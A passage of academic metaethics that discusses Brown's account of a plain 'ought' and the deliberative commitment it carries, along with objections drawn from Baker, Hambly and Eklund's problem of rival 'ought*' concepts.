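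If Brown is right, the plain "ought" isn't one more rival concept, and we can explain its authority without metaphor. On this view, a person who judges that he ought simpliciter to spare the king is committed to intending to spare him, and his attitudes are incoherent if he doesn't. Baker might ask whether this commitment is a psychological fact or another "ought". Brown needs it to be more than a strong desire, since people often fail to act on their judgments. But we already recognize other incoherent combinations of attitudes, such as intending to do something while believing it impossible, so the commitment doesn't seem especially hard to explain.

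The defence supports the idea of a plain "ought" better than it supports the claim that there are facts about what we plainly ought to do. Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, distinguishes philosophers who deny such facts because they think the concept is defective from those who deny them for other reasons. The second group can accept everything Brown says about what it is to make a plain "ought" judgment and still think that no such judgment about Gyges is true, much as an atheist can understand what believers mean by "God" without believing that God exists.

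Brown also allows that a claim about what someone ought to do simpliciter, with no "morally" or "prudentially" attached, may be true only relative to a standard, as long as that standard governs deliberation. Eklund's problem therefore returns, because another community's "ought*" could commit its members to act in just the way Brown describes while depending on a different standard. The dinner guest may find out what she ought to do simpliciter, and someone from that community could still truly tell her that it isn't what she ought* to do.
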